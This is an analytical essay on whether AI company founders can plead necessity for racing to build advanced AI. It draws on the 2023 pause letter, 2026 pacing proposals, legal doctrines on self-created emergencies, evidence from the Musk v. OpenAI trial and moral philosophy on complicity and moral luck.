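### The pause that companies declined in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major laboratory did so. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI.

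Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause "made little sense back then," because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

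This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but the letter also proposed that companies spend the pause agreeing on safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Developers would also work with governments on regulators, certification and liability rules. People could have started on all of this without a model that could deceive them. Three years later, slow progress by governments was among Anthropic's reasons for giving up its promise to pause. Also, fewer companies were near the frontier in 2023, so an agreement would have needed fewer signatures.

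A pause might not have prevented the conflict. Six months might well have been too short to build much, and governments that preferred growth in 2026, with far more evidence of danger, might have ignored the letter's advice in 2023. Amodei also did something to prevent the conflict when he testified to the US Senate in favour of regulation that July. But someone who took Marcus's principle seriously would have seen more use for those six months than Amodei does.

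### Pacing and the White House Accord

By the summer of 2026 the idea had returned as "pacing," or slowing the improvement of AI without halting it. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In September Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies and democratic governments would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

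The evaluators matter most when a company's promise depends on what its rivals do. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. If its rivals do the same, each company will have a much better idea of whether the others are being careful, and somebody will be able to test the promise "we would stop if they did."

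Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." If he is right, it would let the companies fulfil both of the duties that now seem to conflict, which is what Marcus wanted institutions to do.

His November essay added proposals for legislation, including a limit on how quickly companies may use AI to build better AI. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much more powerful model help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Comparing the two figures gives a rough idea of how much delay Anthropic is willing to accept alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing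 a policy framework on the speed of research.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its progress in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in general release. Nolan reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, and that its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down. Anthropic delayed a model nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, and because the delay is voluntary, the company can end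 it at any time.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 concerned the whole industry, and Amodei says the steps it advocated were similar to embedded evaluators. Advocating such steps doesn't make any company take them, and evaluators who only check and report can't limit how fast a company develops AI. But the 2023 letter called on companies to arrange outside checks, among other things, during a six-month pause. Such checks would have been useful to Anthropic in February, when it decided that it could not promise to be careful unless it knew that others were.

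## How law treats people who create their own emergency

Courts and legislatures have long had to decide whether people who cause an emergency can use it as a defence. Their answers are more detailed than those of philosophers, with different rules for different degrees of fault. They apply to AI founders only by analogy, because the cases concern campers, drunk drivers and governments, and founding an AI company is legal, so a founder doesn't need a defence in court.

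### Necessity and duress

A person who breaks the law to prevent something worse may plead necessity, also known as choice of evils. The commentary to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* gives the example of someone who drives at night without proper lights to get help putting out a fire. Duress is a defense for someone who breaks the law because another person uses or threatens unlawful force that a reasonably firm person could not resist.

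Lawyers usually treat necessity as a justification and duress as an excuse. A founder's claim that racing is the lesser evil therefore resembles necessity, while duress is closer to a request for sympathy instead of blame. Competition is not itself duress, because a rival that trains a larger model isn't threatening anyone with unlawful force.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, limits both defences for people who caused their own predicament. Under the code's definitions, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person should be aware of such a risk but isn't, and in both cases the lapse must be gross.

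Section 3.02(2) says that someone who recklessly or negligently brought about a choice of evils can't plead necessity to an offence for which that degree of fault is enough to convict. Let $f$ be the person's fault in causing the emergency and $m$ the least fault the offence requires, with 1 for negligence, 2 for recklessness and 3 for purpose. For a negligent or reckless person,

$$\text{necessity is lost} \iff m \le f$$

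Suppose a man drives his camper through a dry forest, knowing that its muffler throws sparks. He starts a fire that heads for a town, and he burns a farmer's field to stop it. He was reckless, so $f = 2$. He can still plead necessity if he is charged with an offence that requires purpose, such as intentional arson, but not if he is charged with recklessly destroying property. If he should have known about the muffler but didn't, then $f = 1$, and he loses the defence only against a charge of negligence. If the muffler was new and failed without warning, he keeps the defence against every charge.

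Section 2.09(2) is harsher about duress. It treats negligence the same way, but someone who recklessly got into a situation where coercion was probable loses the defence for every offence. If the man joined a gang that he knew forced its members to commit crimes, and the gang then threatened him into burning the field, he could not plead duress even to intentional arson. Under the code, a reckless person therefore loses an excuse more readily than a justification. Similarly, the forfeiture argument threatens a founder's request for sympathy more than the claim that continuing is the lesser evil.

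Section 3.02(2) also applies to people who were reckless or negligent "in appraising the necessity" for what they did. By analogy, a founder who was right to enter the race could still lose the plea if he carelessly exaggerated how much worse his rivals are.

The code has had limited influence. Hoffheimer reports in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have never enacted a general necessity defence, although courts in many states recognize one. *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* (DeGirolami, 2009) surveys the rules on people who create their own necessity. Colorado denies them the defence if any of their conduct gave rise to the situation. New York follows the most common rule, which denies it only if they were at fault. No state that has considered the question allows the defence to someone who created the emergency on purpose.

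Colorado's rule shows why people shouldn't lose the defence merely because they caused the emergency. As DeGirolami notes, the code's drafters pointed out that such a rule would deny the defence to a man who speeds to get his pregnant wife to hospital, since he helped to create that emergency.

### Robinson's two judgments

The American criminal-law scholar Paul Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, argued that people should keep the necessity defence even when they caused the emergency. Once a fire is heading for a town, everyone should want whoever can stop it by burning a firebreak in a farmer's field to do so. If the man who started the fire knows that he will have no defence, he has less reason to save the town. Denying him the defence would also let the farmer lawfully stop him from burning the field, even though the farmer would have no right to stop a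 neighbour doing the same thing.

Robinson would treat the burning of the field as justified and then judge the man separately for starting the fire. The second judgment depends on his state of mind about the field when he started the fire. If he started it to create a pretext for burning an enemy's farm, he is guilty of intentionally destroying the farm. If he only knew that someone might have to burn the field, he is guilty of recklessly destroying it. If he was not even negligent about the field, he is liable only for whatever offence he committed by starting the fire.

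The legal philosopher Larry Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, thinks it obvious that someone can be blamed for creating an emergency and cleared of what they then do in it, since a person can be culpable at one time and not at a later one. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that most criminal-law theorists favour this approach but calls it "seemingly paradoxical," because a defendant who seeks to be cleared of the later act can incriminate himself over the earlier one. A founder who says "we had no good option" runs the same risk, since people will naturally ask how the company got into that position.

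Under Robinson's method, critics must also specify what a founder was careless about. He complained that the Model Penal Code leaves this unclear. The man with the camper might have been careless about the muffler, about starting a fire, or about creating a need to burn somebody's field. Similarly, a founder may have been careless about how rivals would respond to a first model without being careless about a rushed release six years later. To blame him for having to rush, a critic needs to show that when he entered the race, he foresaw, or should have foreseen, that he would face that kind of decision.

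The earlier act doesn't have to be illegal. In one of Robinson's examples, a man falsely writes to a violent acquaintance that he has the acquaintance's stolen watch, hoping to provoke an attack and kill him in self-defence. Sending the letter is not a crime, but Robinson would hold the man liable for murder or attempted murder because he meant to bring about the killing. On this view, a founder could not answer a critic just by pointing out that founding a company is legal. But Robinson also allows people to justify or excuse the earlier act. A founder who says that entering the race was the lesser evil when the company began is offering such a defence.

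DeGirolami mainly objects that Robinson is too generous about the later act. His example, adapted from a Massachusetts appeal he argued as a prosecutor, concerns a couple, Joe and Jane, who have been drinking. Jane says Joe stabbed her in the head with a broken bottle, but he says it was an accident. She is bleeding heavily, he can't find a phone, and the neighbours can't help. He drives her to hospital drunk, and the police arrest him. DeGirolami thinks that calling the drive justified means approving of it, and that people would approve much less if Joe had stabbed her than if he had merely found her injured. If Joe knowingly or recklessly caused the emergency, DeGirolami would presume that he has no defence, unless evidence showed that the harm he avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he chose.

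I think DeGirolami is right that Joe deserves little credit, but this doesn't show that the drive was wrong. DeGirolami says that the drive, considered in isolation, was "the right thing to do," and that a jury might well acquit under his own proposal. Robinson can agree that Joe deserves no applause and still punish him for the stabbing. Likewise, a founder who is right to continue a race he helped to create may deserve no applause for continuing, and can still be blamed for helping to create it.

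Robinson's second judgment is also difficult in practice. It requires a jury to work out what someone thought, perhaps years earlier, about an event that had not yet happened, and he concedes that this is complicated. It may be somewhat easier with AI founders, because several of them wrote down their fears before the race reached its present speed.

### Necessity between states

International law has a stricter rule, at least on paper. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. Article 25 lets a state plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach also must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international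 community as a whole. Even if a state meets both conditions, article 25(2)(b) bars the plea if "the State has contributed to the situation of necessity."

The rule's text doesn't mention fault. Diamond discusses this "noncontribution" rule in connection with pandemics, where it might apply to many governments, since most could have prepared better. The Commission's commentary softens the rule by requiring a contribution that is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral," which leaves courts to decide how much is substantial.

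The leading case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned its share of the work, arguing that the project threatened the environment. The court accepted that the environment could be an essential interest but found that the danger was not certain or imminent enough and that Hungary had other ways of dealing with it. It added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity in any case, because it had helped to bring the situation about. Hungary had asked for slower work in 1983, mostly for economic reasons, and for faster work in 1989, three months before it suspended the project.

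Hungary pleaded necessity to justify stopping a project it had come to think dangerous, whereas AI founders plead it to justify continuing. But the court's reasoning about contribution to the emergency would apply to either plea. The court considered Hungary's conduct throughout the project as well as its decision to sign the treaty. A founder's conduct since entering the race would matter in the same way, including any times the company pushed for speed.

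Two tribunals reached opposite results about Argentina's economic crisis of 2001 and 2002. Argentina had promised gas companies that they could calculate their charges in dollars, but withdrew the promise in an emergency law of January 2002. American investors brought claims under the same investment treaty. In *CMS* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity. It found that the crisis was severe but fell short of total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that government policies had contributed significantly to the crisis, even though outside factors had made it worse. It ordered Argentina to pay about $133 million.

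In *LG&E* (2006), the tribunal excused Argentina from liability for the period from December 2001 to April 2003. It relied mainly on an emergency clause in the treaty but thought that article 25 supported the same conclusion. It said that the investors had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis, and that the government had tried to make the crisis less severe.

The tribunals were judging the same crisis, so it seems to matter a lot who has to prove contribution. The *LG&E* tribunal expected the investors to prove it, and they failed. Critics of AI founders could fail too, because it is hard to measure how much any one company added to the race. Many founders may keep their plea if critics have to prove a substantial contribution, but few will if founders have to disprove one. Article 25 is also all-or-nothing, although contribution is a matter of degree. A state that caused a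 fifth of its own crisis can keep the plea while a state that caused half loses it entirely.

### What each model implies for a founder

These rules suggest three models. Under full forfeiture, people who cause an emergency can't use it as a defence at all, though legal systems differ over whether contributing to it is enough or they must also be at fault. Under proportional forfeiture, which is roughly the Model Penal Code's rule for necessity, people lose the defence only against accusations that match their level of fault in causing the emergency. Under Robinson's model, people keep the defence for what they do in the emergency but are judged separately for causing it.

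Suppose three people each start an AI company that makes the race substantially worse, and each now says continuing is the lesser evil. The innocent founder consulted sceptics and had good reason to expect the company would reduce the danger. The negligent founder never considered how rivals would respond, though any careful person would have. The reckless founder knew the company would probably increase the danger and started it for the money.

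| Model | Innocent founder | Negligent founder | Reckless founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full forfeiture for substantial contribution | Loses the plea | Loses the plea | Loses the plea |
| Full forfeiture for fault | Keeps the plea | Loses the plea | Loses the plea |
| Forfeiture in proportion to fault | Keeps the plea | Loses it only against a charge of negligence | Loses it against charges of negligence or recklessness |
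| Two separate judgments | Keeps the plea and has no wrongful entry to answer for | Keeps the plea but answers for entering negligently | Keeps the plea but answers for entering recklessly |

Proportional forfeiture is the hardest model to apply outside a courtroom, because moral criticism has no list of offences with a degree of fault attached to each. The nearest equivalent is that the reckless founder could use necessity to answer the accusation that he is deliberately endangering people but, oddly, not the lesser accusation that he has been reckless with their lives.

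Several real founders warned about the danger before they had companies, so any of them who were wrong to enter the race are more likely to resemble the reckless founder than the negligent one. But under the code, taking a known risk is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable, so a founder with a good enough reason to enter resembles the innocent founder.

Full forfeiture for any substantial contribution is too harsh, since the innocent founder loses the plea despite having done everything anyone could reasonably ask. Requiring fault spares that founder but gives the other two no reason to prefer the safest course from now on, even though Donagan and his critics agree that wrongdoers still have better and worse options. A defender of full forfeiture could reply that the rule discourages others from entering the race. DeGirolami doubts that it would deter someone like Joe, who isn't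 thinking about legal defences when he picks up a bottle. Founders plan further ahead than Joe, but the threat of losing a moral argument probably won't deter many people who expect to make a fortune.

The model of two judgments is the most plausible of the three for moral purposes. It lets a critic condemn a founder's entry without claiming that stopping today would be best. But it protects the founder less than it may seem to, because the later act must still meet the ordinary conditions for necessity. Hawaii requires the harm to be imminent, and Massachusetts requires that the person had no effective legal alternative. Burning the field plainly helped to save the town, whereas training a more powerful AI model may increase the danger. A founder who could slow down without making things worse cannot plead necessity, even if he entered the race innocently.

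A founder also has to pass both judgments more than once. The man with the camper burns one field and the emergency is over, but an AI company that rushes out a model in response to its rivals may help cause the next emergency. A founder who could not have known at the start how rivals would react has much less excuse by the fourth model, after watching them react to the first three.

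## Whether founding the AI companies was wrong

The forfeiture argument depends on the premise that the founders did wrong by entering the field. A founder who had a good enough reason to enter has nothing to forfeit. The reason founders usually give has three steps:

1. Somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway.
2. If a careful company joins the field, the total risk is lower than if it stays out.
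3. So a careful founder was permitted to start a company, and perhaps obliged to.

Even if AI was coming anyway, a careful newcomer might speed up everyone else and leave the world worse off. And even if the newcomer lowers the total risk, that doesn't always make it permissible to do something dangerous. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also started their companies at different times over thirteen years, with very different evidence, so entering may have been wrong for some of them but not others.

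### What the founders said at the time

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, when hardly any company was openly trying to build artificial general intelligence. They knew about the danger, and in an online interview the next year Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. But there was no race to join, so "somebody will build it anyway" was a forecast about companies that mostly didn't exist yet. A better argument for founding DeepMind is that people who worry about a technology have the most influence over it if they start early.

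Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early backer and board member of DeepMind, took a similar view of money. He said in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (Semafor, 2023) that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care." Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the following year other people who worried about AI cited Google's dominance as their reason to start a competitor.

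The evidence about OpenAI is much richer, because Musk's lawsuit against the company brought out its founders' private emails. Altman made most of the defence in a message to Musk on May 25, 2015, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. He had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the top fifty researchers. He gave no reason for thinking AI unstoppable or for distrusting Google, though he may have felt that Musk did not need one.

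Altman's June 2015 plan, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, included some real precautions. Safety would be "a first-class requirement," a foundation would own the technology, and the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. Altman also wanted to delay a letter about regulation until the laboratory was running, and Musk agreed to everything.

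OpenAI was competing with DeepMind from its first day. As OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February 2016 Musk was telling his colleagues to do whatever it took to hire the best people, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind."

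The founders also received a warning. Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach "may increase the risk to the world." The writer worried about OpenAI's enthusiasm for publishing its work, and linked to "Should AI Be Open?", a blog post by Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied within the hour. He said that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes." His reply answered the concern about openness, but nobody in the exchange asked whether adding a second laboratory was itself dangerous.

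Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. According to Alexander, he said in a 2017 podcast that he feared an "arms race" in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate. He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander says Amodei's faction usually lost such arguments. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Amodei and several colleagues left and started Anthropic in 2021 partly because they thought OpenAI did not focus enough on safety.

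Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to get control of it. He started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the call for a six-month pause, and announced it publicly in July. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, reports that Musk said AGI looked like it was going to happen, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant," and that spectators can't do much to influence the outcome. He also wanted to avoid "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI."

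### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. It went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after three weeks, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The court therefore didn't decide whether anyone had betrayed OpenAI's mission, and the case was never about whether founding OpenAI was wise.

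The testimony mostly confirmed the founders' stated reasons. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Altman testified that they started it partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Fortune, 2026). The witnesses had billions of dollars at stake, which gave them reason to remember noble motives, but emails from 2015 and 2016 support their accounts. Musk complained to his colleagues about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" eight years before he sued.

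The documents also suggest a financial motive. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) called the notes the most damaging piece of evidence for Musk's claim that the others had deceived him. Walzer's politician had mixed motives too, so wanting to be rich doesn't by itself make founding a company wrong.

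An email that Sutskever and Brockman sent the same month is worse for the defence, although it does them credit. They told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI," and that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They admitted that they had not objected sooner because they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. Less than two years after the launch, money had already affected their judgment about the danger OpenAI was supposed to prevent.

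Musk's own record also weakened his position. He testified that the people building AGI should not need to make a profit, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). In November 2015 he had written that OpenAI would "probably" do better as an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it. OpenAI (2024), in a post published during the litigation, adds that he set up a for-profit company for the project in 2017. Gonzalez Rogers made the same complaint as the critics when she observed, with the jury out of the room, that the risks had not stopped Musk from building his own company "in the exact same space" (SecurityWeek, *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*).

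### Whether AI was coming anyway

Altman may well have been right that nobody could stop AI forever. By 2015 people in several countries were working on it, the hardware was improving quickly and the commercial rewards were obvious. But a founder also needs to ask whether AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and whether a new company would make that more likely.

Let $p$ be the chance that powerful AI arrives too early in this sense if the founder stays out, and $r$ the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Entering changes these to $p'$ and $r'$. If we ignore any risk from AI that arrives later, entering lowers the total risk only when

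$$p'r' < pr, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{r'}{r} < \frac{p}{p'}$$

If early arrival was 95% likely and the new company makes it 97% likely, the company has to reduce the chance of catastrophe given early arrival by only about 2% of its original value to be worth having. If the company instead raises the chance of early arrival from 60% to 80%, it has to reduce that risk by more than a quarter. Someone who assumes that AI is inevitable can therefore justify entering with very little evidence that the company will do any good.

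OpenAI's founders had reason to think that they would make AI arrive sooner. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that nobody could yet build it because "we lack key ideas," and that top people produce powerful ideas. If so, a laboratory that gathers top people and urges them to hurry should get the ideas sooner. Some of those researchers would probably have had the same ideas at Google, but by July 2017 Sutskever thought OpenAI needed to have the best AI results each year and to expand from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. Such a plan could hardly succeed without speeding up progress.

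The founders also did little to find out whether governments could slow AI down. Altman put the laboratory ahead of his letter on regulation. Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, though OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about that. A serious campaign for regulation would have cost much less than the billion dollars that Musk wanted OpenAI to announce. It might have failed, as governments did not stop the race even in 2023, when the evidence was far stronger, but nobody could have known this in advance.

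The claim of inevitability was much more reasonable when Anthropic started, because OpenAI and Google were already training large models. Critics point out that safety-minded people had helped to bring this about. Semafor's sources described Amodei as a key figure at OpenAI who pushed forward the language models that became ChatGPT. If they are right, Anthropic's founders had helped to cause some of the progress that was coming anyway by 2021, though how much they sped it up is an empirical question. This doesn't refute the defence of Anthropic, since its founders had to respond to the situation as it was in 2021, but the defence doesn't extend to their earlier work.

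### Whether a careful newcomer lowers the risk

Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer understands its inner workings, and whether anyone is willing to hold it back. Amodei says Anthropic's founders believed that a company that did these things well "could reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without it.

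Most of the reduction would have to come from changing other companies. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes three ways it could work. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt. Its reputation for responsible practices attracts good staff, so rivals competing for the same people have to match those practices. And its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei insists that he doesn't mean hurrying to finish a safe system before a rival finishes a dangerous one.

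A rough calculation shows why the effect on rivals matters so much. Let $s$ be the chance that the newcomer, rather than a rival, builds the decisive system, $c$ the risk of catastrophe if it does, and $v$ the risk if a rival does. Then the total risk with the newcomer in the field is

$$R = sc + (1-s)v$$

Suppose the risk without the newcomer is 20%. The newcomer is twice as careful, so $c$ is 10%, and it has a one-in-four chance of winning the race.

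| How rivals respond to the newcomer | Risk if a rival builds it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 20% | 17.5% |
| They copy its precautions | 16% | 14.5% |
| They hurry | 24% | 20.5% |

The numbers are invented. The newcomer is equally careful in every row, but in the last row it does more harm than good, even though it is twice as safe as any other company. A founder therefore can't show that his company makes the world safer just by showing that it is more careful than its rivals.

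A founder also has to stay careful. In 2026, Tallinn told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, that the AI companies "don't really have much free will," or hadn't until recently, because each had to release its best model as quickly as possible to attract revenue and investment. If that's true, careful people who start a company may soon behave much like everyone else. Tallinn saw an exception in Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which he hoped would relieve the pressure on other companies. But he had no direct part in that decision, and he said that each stakeholder had less of a voice as Anthropic grew. This is a problem for careful investors who hope to make a company careful by funding it.

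The choice Musk poses between being a spectator and being a participant leaves out most of the alternatives. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit that studies alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn the public. Alexander mentions both as evidence that people outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Their careers also show that someone who knew as much as the founders could work on the problem without starting another competing company.

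Founders can answer that outsiders have less influence. A nonprofit has no frontier model, so it can't set an example of how to release one, and companies may ignore its advice. This is the best reason for preferring a company to a nonprofit, and a fairly good one. But it applies only to founders who have good reason to expect rivals to copy their precautions as well as their speed.

### When every founder reasons this way

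OpenAI's founders entered the race because they didn't trust Google and DeepMind. Anthropic's founders entered partly because they didn't trust OpenAI to be safe. Musk, who had helped start OpenAI to compete with Google, later started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Each group had a plausible complaint about the existing companies, and each added another company that the next group could object to.

The reasoning spreads because almost anyone can use it. A founder only needs to believe that AI is coming and that he would be more careful than the people already building it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI is itself a threat to humanity. If he is right, a rule that every careful person should enter the race could be dangerous even if each of them is as careful as they think.

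Tallinn saw the problem when he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation." By April 2023 he thought his strategy of steering AI through investment had failed. He still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than other laboratories, but he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing its dangerous work.

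In a later online discussion, he responded to people who often ask why he invests in AI if he is so worried about it. He said they are usually wrong to assume that AI would not happen, or would happen much more slowly, without his money, since prominent founders can easily raise funds. But he accepted that the criticism is fair if he thinks of himself as choosing a policy for everyone in his position. One worried investor may make little difference by staying out, but if all of them stay out, a new company loses an important source of early support and some of its claim to be the responsible choice.

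Tallinn didn't conclude that he should have refused to invest in Anthropic. A world in which he had declined didn't seem obviously better to him, and his investments also pay for his donations to AI safety. That is a reasonable position for someone who doubts that other investors would follow his example. Founders have a weaker defense than Tallinn because they are harder to replace. Venture capitalists could have replaced his money, but it's much less clear that another group would have started Anthropic.

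Even honest founders who reason well can go wrong in this situation. Suppose ten people are each considering whether to start an AI company, that doing so would in fact make the world more dangerous, and that each has a 10% chance of mistakenly concluding the opposite. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations in which any one member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member tends to decide for everyone. AI founders read the same essays and move in the same social circles, so their errors aren't independent. This offers little reassurance, because people who share a mistake may all act on it.

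Someone who knows about the curse should give extra weight to the judgment of well-informed people who decided to stay out. Going first can still be right, since a rule against it would have stopped many good companies. But most companies that turn out to be mistakes lose only their investors' money.

### "Someone else will do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a version of the founders' excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It." One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would take it if he refused. Another is the argument that Britain might as well sell arms to South Africa, because otherwise the French would.

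Glover separated this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred hungry bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. They later feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he hasn't harmed anybody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm even if nobody could perceive his part of it. A founder therefore can't excuse himself by saying that his company added only a little to an enormous race.

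The scientist's excuse is harder to dismiss, because if someone else would do identical work, his refusal doesn't directly protect anyone. Glover thought that people who argue this way should also consider side effects, such as the example they set. A scientist's refusal may encourage others to refuse, while taking the job makes it look more respectable.

AI founders are in a different position from the British arms dealer. If Britain refuses to sell guns to South Africa and France sells them instead, South Africa gets the same guns. But Google carried on after Altman entered in 2015, as it would have if he had stayed out, so he didn't take its place. "Someone else will do it" could show at most that OpenAI added nothing to the danger, and only if a second laboratory makes no difference to the first. Altman had heard about DeepMind's counteroffers by the day OpenAI launched, so he knew a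 second laboratory would make some difference.

The founders also argue that they would do the work better than others would. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973 as a criticism of utilitarianism. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague can get him a job researching it. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research much more zealously. A utilitarian will say that George should take the job because that would slow the research down. Williams disagreed with this reasoning. He thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that it is a mistake to treat George's deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation.

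George has a better reason to take the job than a founder has to start an AI company, because the laboratory has only one vacancy and by filling it he keeps someone else out. He can also slow the work down from inside, whereas a founder who works slowly soon falls behind the frontier. If Williams was right that George may still refuse, founders were surely free to stay out as well, though it's less clear that they were obliged to. Many people would say that George may take the job if he honestly expects to do some good there, and they could say the same about a founder.

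If entering was permitted but not required, a founder who entered can deny having done wrong. But he can't call that decision tragic on the grounds that every option was wrong, because he could have stayed out without doing wrong. This leaves open whether every option he has now is wrong.

### Judging by evidence or by outcome

In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a debate on strategy between Amodei, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. The record is evidence that Amodei's concern was sincere, but it also means that when he founded Anthropic, he had been thinking about the danger for about eight years, and about races between companies for four years. This makes it more important that he had a good reason for entering.

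Whether founding the AI companies was justified might depend on what happens next. In "Moral Luck," Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to live on a Pacific island because he thinks he can become a great artist there. He can't know beforehand whether he is right. Williams argued that if anything justifies his choice, it will be his success, and that only some kinds of failure would count against him. If he injures his hand on the voyage and never paints again, he hasn't found out whether he was wrong about himself. If he gets there and paints badly, he was wrong, and nothing justifies what he did to his family.

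A founder's gamble has the same structure. The theory behind Anthropic's founding succeeds only if AI goes better because the founders were there, and it fails if their rivals became faster without becoming more careful. If AI turns out well because the alignment problem was easy all along, the founders would be lucky, but their theory would not have been right, because the world would have been fine without them. If a war destroys the chip factories and stops AI development for decades, nobody would learn whether careful companies make the industry safer. Amodei has said that Anthropic's record validates its strategy, but most of the danger he describes is still ahead.

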